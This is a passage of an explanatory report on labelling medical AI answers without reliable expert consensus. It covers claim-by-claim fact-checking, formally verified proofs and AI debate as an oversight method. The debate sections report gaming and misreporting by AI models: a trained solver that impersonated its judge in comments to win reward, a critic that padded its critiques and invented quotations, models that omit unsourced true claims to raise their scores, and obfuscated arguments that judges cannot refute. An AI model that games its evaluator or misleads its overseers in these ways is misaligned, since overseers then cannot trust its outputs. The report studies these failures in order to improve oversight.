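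Developers who want to use such results need to keep each file as it stood when the panel voted, along with every member's vote and the model's answer. When a biopsy or other strong result arrives, they can replace the label on that file and score every model again. Correcting only the files where the model and the panel disagreed would bias the scores again, so developers also need results for a random sample of the files where they agreed.

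That sample can improve the labels of patients whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose a developer follows up 40 randomly chosen files with the same misleading laboratory result, and the majority label proves correct on 12. The estimated accuracy is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The whole interval is below 50%, so these labels are unsuitable as a reward. The developer could leave them out of training or, if there are only two possible diagnoses, switch each label to the other diagnosis and expect about 70% to be right.

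Known results can also show which experts deserve more weight. In the earlier example, the statistical method rated three physicians as perfect because they shared a rule of thumb and always agreed. On 200 files with known results, those three would each be right about 160 times and the two independent physicians about 180 times each, so the developer would know that the method had ranked them in the wrong order.

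With enough follow-up, researchers can replace the experts' categories with ones based on outcomes. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a new grading system with four risk groups. Its developers built it from at least ten years of outcomes in 2,647 patients and found it superior to the current five grades. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* suggests that training a model directly on long-term follow-up may be better than teaching it to repeat pathologists' grades. The predictions of a model trained on follow-up reflect how patients fared under the treatments of the time, so they may need correcting when treatment improves.

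A later outcome usually applies to the answer as a whole. If a patient recovers after following a plan that combined a diagnosis, two drugs and a referral, the recovery doesn't show which parts of the plan were right, and one of the drugs may have been unnecessary.

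## Checking an answer piece by piece

A physician who has never seen a rare disease can still look up a blood result, redo a calculation or read a journal article. If a model's answer can be divided into subclaims that people can check separately, a panel might be able to confirm a diagnosis that none of its members would have made.

Take a 50-year-old man with bone pain, weak muscles and three recent fractures. Most of the panel diagnose osteoporosis. The model diagnoses tumour-induced osteomalacia, a rare disease in which a small tumour releases the hormone FGF23. The hormone makes the kidneys lose phosphate, and the bones soften. Suppose the model is right. Its answer contains five subclaims:

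| Subclaim | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| His blood phosphate has been low for a year | Anyone who can read the record |
| Some tumours release FGF23, which makes the kidneys lose phosphate | Anyone who can search the medical literature |
| His kidneys return only 65% of the phosphate they filter to the blood | A calculator, given four laboratory values |
| A blood test will find too much FGF23 | A laboratory |
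| A tumour explains all this better than any other cause | A physician who knows the other causes |

The calculation uses creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter but hardly reabsorb. The share of phosphate that returns to the blood is

1 − (urine phosphate × blood creatinine) / (blood phosphate × urine creatinine).

If the four values are 20, 0.07, 0.5 and 8 millimoles per litre, the result is 1 − 1.4/4 = 0.65, or 65%. Healthy kidneys usually return more than 85%, so this patient is losing phosphate in his urine. A person can check this without having heard of the disease.

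The inference in the last row still requires medical judgment, but less than the original question did. The physicians only have to decide whether something else could explain facts they have already confirmed, rather than think of the disease themselves.

### Splitting text into facts

Most automated versions of this idea descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). They asked language models for short biographies of 183 people and split each one into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Annotators looked up every fact in Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to score, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues also automated the checking, and their program's estimates were within 2% of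 the human scores.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead of relying on a single source. *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure but replaced Google with Wikipedia. Its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, compared with 0.82 for unsupported facts. The "unsupported" label may therefore depend more than the "supported" label on which source is searched.

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to medicine by checking text about a patient against that patient's own record. For each statement, their system retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the clinical notes. A language model then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". They tested it on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays.

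VeriFact matched the clinicians' label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims in summaries written by a language model. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the atomic claims. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

That comparison favours VeriFact, because its score measures agreement with a majority vote of three clinicians, while the clinicians' score measures agreement with one colleague. If each label were either right or wrong and errors were independent, two clinicians who agreed 84.7% of the time would each be right about 92% of the time, about the same as VeriFact. On atomic claims, the same calculation puts the clinicians at about 94%, ahead of VeriFact.

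So this method still relies on a majority vote, though on an easier question. Most clinicians can tell whether the notes mention a drug by reading them. They had more trouble with possible errors. Among statements from the model's summaries that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "Not Supported", agreement was only about a third. This is partly because the selection leaves out every statement that all three accepted.

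### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, even one that no expert understands. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and results already proved.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the collection includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

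The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

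When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians no longer have to search it for a sign error. They still have to read the formal statement to see whether it means what the author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code's definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would be right to accept the proof, even though the theorem it proves is not about primes.

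Checking the statements takes far less reading than checking the proofs. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate directory and using software to verify the proofs against them.

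A Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result.

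Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

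Mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct have so far learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). This is encouraging for labelling, because it means people can be confident in a result without being able to follow the argument for it.

Checking is less certain in medicine, because the premises are facts about the world. A proof checker could show that a diagnosis follows from laboratory values, but not that the blood came from the right patient. Splitting medical text can also change its meaning, as translation into Lean can. VeriFact split a sentence that listed several tests and findings, and extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. The original sentence didn't mean that, so checking the extracted claim doesn't show whether the original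 is true.

### True parts and a false conclusion

Suppose the man with the fractures had received several iron infusions, and the model's answer didn't mention them. Some iron preparations also raise FGF23 and make the kidneys lose phosphate, so the first four subclaims could all be true even if he had no tumour. Anyone who checked only those four would approve a wrong diagnosis, because the fact that undermines it isn't in the answer.

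Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact can't detect omissions. Min and colleagues' score doesn't penalise them either, so a model can raise its score by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. Physician-written rubrics catch an omission only if a physician thought to include the missing information in the rubric. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines what AI models retain from news articles after discussing them, found that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading.

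Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. One AI-written summary checked by VeriFact stated that a patient had been "intubated due to worsening septic shock". The patient did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but according to the notes, the tube was for a planned procedure. VeriFact caught the error because the cause and effect were still in one claim. If they had been in separate claims, both could have passed.

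*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) exploits this weakness with deceptive texts made entirely of true statements, arranged in an order that implies false causes. It proposes checking the order of events as well as the individual facts.

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by keeping related clauses together, such as a diagnosis and the findings that support it. The researchers grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets". When GPT-5.4 checked snippets instead of atomic claims, its F1 score for detecting false ones rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Weaker models gained less, and some did better with atomic claims when they could also see the full answer. An F1 score of 0.43 is still low, so the best checker made many mistakes.

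The annotators judged 4.9% of the snippets differently as general statements than as applied to the patient in question. A recommendation can be medically sound in general but wrong for a particular patient, and a checker that compares it only with a textbook will approve it.

### How small errors add up

A diagnosis or a proof can depend on many steps. If an answer needs 20 steps, each is 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

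0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The average score across steps would be about 98%, although a third of such answers contain at least one mistake. Each step would have to be about 99.7% reliable for the whole answer to be right 95% of the time.

If the errors are not independent, the probability that every step is right can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Errors often occur together. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate, and they suggest that earlier mistakes were part of the reason. Similarly, the sign error in OpenAI's collection invalidated three manuscripts.

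The arithmetic applies only to steps that are necessary for the conclusion. If two separate ten-step arguments support the same diagnosis and each is sound with probability 0.82, at least one is sound with probability 0.97. A long answer can therefore be reliable if it contains more than one argument for its conclusion.

Checking each step helps a great deal if the checker is good. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one. A 20-step answer that passes is then right in every step about 96% of the time. But if the checker also rejects 2% of right steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject the whole answer, it will reject a third of the answers that contain no mistakes. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) applies a similarly strict rule to sentences in medical answers, counting a sentence as wrong if any claim in it fails.

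These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the checker is a similar model, it may miss exactly the steps that the first model got wrong. People have a related problem when a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can find, and this also affects debate between models.

### Unsupported claims and false ones

Searching the literature for each subclaim makes the label depend on expert consensus again. If a model had diagnosed the man before anyone had linked FGF23 to tumours, it would have been right, but nobody could have found an article that supported the diagnosis. A literature search can't distinguish a newly discovered truth from a fabrication, because neither has a published source.

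An "unsupported" label should mean only that the checker found no source for the claim, since calling it "false" requires evidence against it. Min and colleagues define their score as support from a chosen source rather than truth. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three other assumptions behind the score: support is never debatable, the source doesn't contradict itself, and all facts matter equally. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting the first two, but findings in the medical literature often conflict.

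This distinction is easy to overlook in practice. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked unsupported in the output of PerplexityAI, which searches the web. About a quarter were claims that Wikipedia didn't mention but should have if they were true, such as the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. An omission like this is decent evidence against a claim about a well-documented film, but much weaker evidence against one about a rare disease that few people have studied.

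VeriFact labels a claim "Not Supported" if the notes contradict or only partly support it, and "Not Addressed" if they don't mention it, but it often used the first label when clinicians used the second. This happened most with summaries written by hospital doctors, who knew things that weren't in the available notes, for instance from bedside conversations. Merging the two labels raised VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians on these summaries by 10–15%, so much of the disagreement was over whether a fact was missing or contradicted. The same problem would arise with a model whose answers contained information missing from its checker's sources.

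The confusion does more harm when developers use the check as a reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training includes this kind of check. A program splits each answer into atomic claims and compares them with authoritative sources. This should discourage invented facts, which are a serious problem in medical answers. But if the reward were just the share of claims with a source, an answer with nine established claims and one new, true claim would earn 0.9. Leaving out the new claim would raise the reward to 1.0, so the model would learn to omit true claims that have no source yet.

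A better reward would penalise contradicted claims and treat unsupported ones as undecided. Iqbal and colleagues' checker can abstain when it doesn't find enough evidence. On their test set, leaving out abstentions and low-confidence verdicts raised the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.55, but only 61% of the snippets then received a verdict. The other 39% could include both errors and facts that are not yet in the literature, and more searching may not separate them.

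Sources can also be wrong. Chung and colleagues warn that a mistaken diagnosis may stay in old notes after clinicians have corrected it, and VeriFact will still treat it as true. If most specialists share a mistaken belief, their articles will contradict a model's correct answer, just as their votes would.

### Predicting a test result

A laboratory can check the subclaim about the patient's FGF23 level even if no one has published the answer. The result can arrive within days and bears on one part of the model's response, unlike an outcome such as recovery. It is an independent reference for that subclaim as long as the model makes the prediction before anyone runs the test.

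A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the competing diagnosis makes the result unlikely. Suppose the physicians give the tumour a 5% chance, and FGF23 is high in 90% of patients with such a tumour but only 3% of patients with osteoporosis. A high result multiplies the odds of a tumour by 30, from 1:19 to about 1.6:1, which raises the probability to 61%. The model could then predict that a scan will find the tumour, which would be even harder to get right by luck.

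The physicians can use the result without following the model's reasoning. They mainly need to know how rarely patients with osteoporosis have high FGF23, and osteoporosis is the disease they know well. If a model proposed a disease nobody had described, they could still judge whether its prediction would be surprising under the familiar diagnosis.

A model could also build up an impressive record with predictions that would come true under either diagnosis, such as that the man's next X-ray will show thin bones. If he has had iron infusions, a high FGF23 level counts against osteoporosis but hardly helps to decide between the iron and a tumour, so someone still has to consider the iron as a possible cause.

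## Letting models argue before a judge

A panel that checks only what a model's answer contains would miss the iron infusions, which the answer doesn't mention. A second model might bring them up if it were rewarded for proving the first one wrong. This is the idea behind debate, in which AI models argue over an answer before a less capable judge, who decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) write that debate is meant to help a person select a good answer when AI-proposed solutions are hard to judge.

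In the case of the man with the fractures, one model would argue for a tumour, and the other would reply that his medication list includes several infusions of an iron preparation that raises FGF23. The physicians could check this by reading the list and looking up the drug, even if none of them had thought of the iron.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than sustaining it

A model that argues for a false answer has to defend every part of it, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the first model supports the flawed part with further claims, the opponent can attack one of those. The dispute narrows until it reaches a question simple enough for the judge to settle.

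Debate keeps the judge's work small. Suppose an answer rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. Someone who checked everything would have to answer 10,000 questions at the lowest level. A debate follows only one path down, so the judge answers one question, but the opponent has to choose the right subclaim to attack at each level.

Developers can also use the judge's decision as a reward. If the judge chooses the true side with probability *q*, an honest debater receives 2*q* − 1 more reward on average than a dishonest one. The same factor determined whether majority labels push a model towards the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) similarly proposes comparing procedures by how strongly each favours truth-telling over deception.

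Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for one answer, without an opponent. In many experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles the ordinary use of a chatbot, where a person reads its explanation and approves or rejects it.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't read. Debate helped the judges more than consultancy did, and human judges outperformed model judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weak or no gains when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A quotation from a hidden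 story can settle a question by itself, but physicians who read the same file as the model have less to gain from quotations.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs. Each offered a true statement and a false one. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then lost interest.

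Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In a separate consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Part of the gain may come from the low starting point. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If they had all guessed at random after reading, about 46 would have been right, which would also look like an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't show that judges finished above chance. Another group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading debates. A low start can't explain that rise, but the rise was not significant after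 the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

That other group then discussed the question for a few minutes, and their accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.2%. Voting did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' separate answers in a vote weighted by each person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. A plain majority reached 62.5%. These figures come from a reanalysis of answers the researchers had already collected.

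After a debate, people's more confident judgments were more often right. In this analysis, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold, so selecting labels this way would discard most of them.

Most of these participants probably did not care much about supersonic aviation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific sources.

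| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Much of debate's advantage came from the harm that consultancy did. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Wen and colleagues found the same danger with persuasive wrong answers, and an opponent seems to reduce it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

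Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was under five points and could be due to chance. The sceptics were right about 60% of the time before any argument, so their results don't show what debate does for people who share a mistaken belief and are usually wrong, like the physicians on the misleading files.

### Models as judges

Elasky and colleagues gave their judge a task closer to a labelling panel's, which was to decide whether a proposed solution to a problem was right. One model, the proposer, wrote and defended the solution. Another, the critic, assessed whether the solution was right and argued for its conclusion, so no model had to defend an answer it had judged to be wrong.

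The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles. The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as both proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. They scored the judge by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

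In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the two failed pairings. In one of these, when the judge heard only the proposer, it worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts. When a critic took part, that share fell to 31% or less.

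Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. Removing the later exchanges left 94–99% of the verdicts in these pairings unchanged.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain in one of them halved when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. But both conditions make sense for a physician panel. A critic with no more medical knowledge than the panel can add little, and a physician who accepts an objection without checking the file is still relying on an unverified opinion.

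Arguments can also expose mistakes in an answer key. While running debates on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, Elasky and colleagues noticed tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions and used the transcripts to build a corrected version of the benchmark. In medicine, a critic's objection to a majority label could likewise give researchers a reason to reopen a case on which the whole panel had agreed.

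Experiments by Carro and colleagues show that a panel of similar judges can fail to benefit from a good argument. The researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it in panels of three or seven. The debate mostly strengthened whatever the judges already believed. In panels of three, accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among judges with the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the false belief.

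During the discussion, judges in the minority often gave way, and correct ones did so more often than wrong ones:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from several models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from several models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

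In the uniform panels, correct minority judges gave way more often than wrong ones even though they were more confident, so low confidence doesn't explain the difference. In the three-judge panels, however, the difference in how often they gave way was not significant after Carro and colleagues accounted for confidence. Some judges may also have kept a false belief because the instructions told them to hold it. For the mixed panels, the researchers used judges from five models and gave them different fictional backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety made the discussion more useful.

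Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change accuracy under any procedure, and requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. These results suggest that panels of physicians who judge debates should have members with different training and collect their votes separately.

### Letting the models change their minds

In most debates, neither side can concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried telling two models to find the exact point on which they differed, examine the evidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They used 620 questions from difficult exams on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. Weaker models served as judges. This is how often they chose the correct answer:

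| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models could change their minds | 62.1% |

Here debate did worse than two separate arguments, perhaps because weak judges can't follow a long dispute. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges with one of the two pairs of models, debate did about three points better than the collaborative discussion.

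The judge contributed little to the 62.1% accuracy. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the researchers found that one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the discussion was, but a judge would need a track record to know which model was stronger.

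Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on the wrong answer. If a physician panel approved whatever two models had agreed on, it would approve these wrong answers too, and the models' choice would be recorded as the physicians' label.

### Training with debate

In all of these experiments, the debaters were already trained models that followed instructions. A model that trains on a judge's decisions, by contrast, has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind using mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded a model whenever a weaker model accepted its solution, and used the known answers only to measure the results.

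The model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its reward kept rising, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called reward hacking. For example, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included comments that impersonated the judge.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers.

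Two percentage points is a small gain, but accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it declined without the critic. In a field without known answers, nobody could see that decline or tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the higher peak.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote ever longer ones and soon won almost every exchange. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words, although this made subtle errors harder to explain. They think models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one.

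Critics told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws became as adversarial as critics told to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. In that setting, letting the solution's author reply to the critic improved both the judge's decisions and the model's accuracy. Replies had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but those involved no training, so the critics had not learned to bluff.

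Physicians have weaknesses that a model could learn, even though they wouldn't be fooled by a comment that pretends to come from them. If the panel tends to overrate a familiar disease, the critic can win by suggesting that disease whenever the model proposes a rarer one. Kenton and colleagues caution that it may be much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible argument in fields without a clear way to verify answers.

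### Arguments too long to refute

Even an honest and capable opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major obstacle for the theory of debate.

Suppose a model argues that two drugs are safe together, using 200 steps about how the liver breaks them down. One step is false, and neither that model nor its opponent can identify it. The opponent has good evidence from another source that the combination is dangerous, but it can only tell the judge that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could make the same claim about a sound argument of the same length. If the judge checks one step at random, there is a 99.5% chance that the step is correct.

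Dividing the steps further doesn't help. If each step rests on 200 smaller ones and only one of those is false, a random path reaches the error once in 40,000 attempts. The original idea that a lie is easy to refute assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the false step.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around the problem. One model, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so it can express doubt about the argument without naming the false step. The debate continues on a subclaim whose probability the prover disputes.

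The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, so that small errors in the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. It also holds only on average over many questions, so the method could fail on a particular one. The estimator has a winning strategy against any dishonest prover, but that strategy can depend on the prover in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn in training.

Li and colleagues explain stability with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of the papers do so, but the claim is false. At most half of the papers can then really support it, so the debater must be wrong about at least one-sixth of them. If the opponent picks a paper at random from the two-thirds, the chance of catching a false one is at least

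(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper is enough to reverse the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the error.

Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, a debater loses by making an argument as fragile as that. Each argument has a sensitivity *ρ*, which is 4 in the example with two-thirds of the papers, and the opponent has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of choosing a false subclaim. After *d* levels, the chance of having followed the error all the way down is at least

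(1/*ρ*)ᵈ.

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would require answering 99³ questions, or about 970,000. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does.

The restriction excludes some sound arguments. If a diagnosis needs 20 steps and all of them must be right, one error overturns it and *ρ* is 20. A diagnosis reached by ruling out every alternative has this problem, because it fails if the physician overlooks one alternative, such as the iron. A diagnosis that several independent findings support is much better suited to debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgments only as yes-or-no answers, with no information about how people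 reach them.

These proofs take the judge's answers to the smallest questions as given. A debate can therefore lead physicians to the conclusion that follows from their own judgments, but it can't correct those judgments. If nearly every physician wrongly believes that a certain blood result rules out the rarer disease, a dishonest debater can steer the argument to that result and win. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Voudouris and colleagues, who reach a similar conclusion about judges' systematic mistakes and suggest that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

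### What physicians would bring to a debate

None of these experiments used physicians as judges. The human judges were mostly lay people answering questions with known answers, so that researchers could score their judgments. Physicians should be better than lay people at checking a medical objection, one of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identified. But they may also be harder to persuade. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more from debate, although that difference could be due to chance.

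Some medical AI systems include a "debate" in which no physician takes part. In You, Tran and colleagues' *BLUEmed* (2026), two models look for wrong medical terms in a clinical note, one using material from the Mayo Clinic and the other from the health website WebMD. If they disagree, they exchange counterarguments. A third model reads their arguments and decides without seeing the note.

The best version of the system correctly classified 69.1% of 597 test notes. Labeling every note as containing an error would have been correct 52% of the time. Experts had deliberately inserted the errors in these notes, so the score doesn't depend on a panel's vote. It measures how well a group of models detects errors, not whether an argument between models helps a physician detect them.

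A physician panel would mainly need debate on cases where it disagrees with the model. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate model and an 80% accurate panel, the model was right in 69 of 100 such cases and the panel in 31. Suppose the physicians vote again after each debate and choose the right side 65% of the time, whether that side is the model's or their own. That is about the best rate among the groups that Carro and colleagues tested. The physicians would label 65 of the 100 cases correctly, up from 31. Adopting the model's answers would give 69, but researchers would need independent evidence of the model's accuracy to know that this was safe.

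The misleading files are a harder test. Each physician was right on 30% of them, and the majority of five was right on 16%. Debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for the lay judges who started at 41%. If it did the same for each physician, and the physicians' errors remained independent, the majority would be right on about 43% of these files. Debate would have to raise each physician's accuracy by more than 20 points for the majority to be right more often than wrong.
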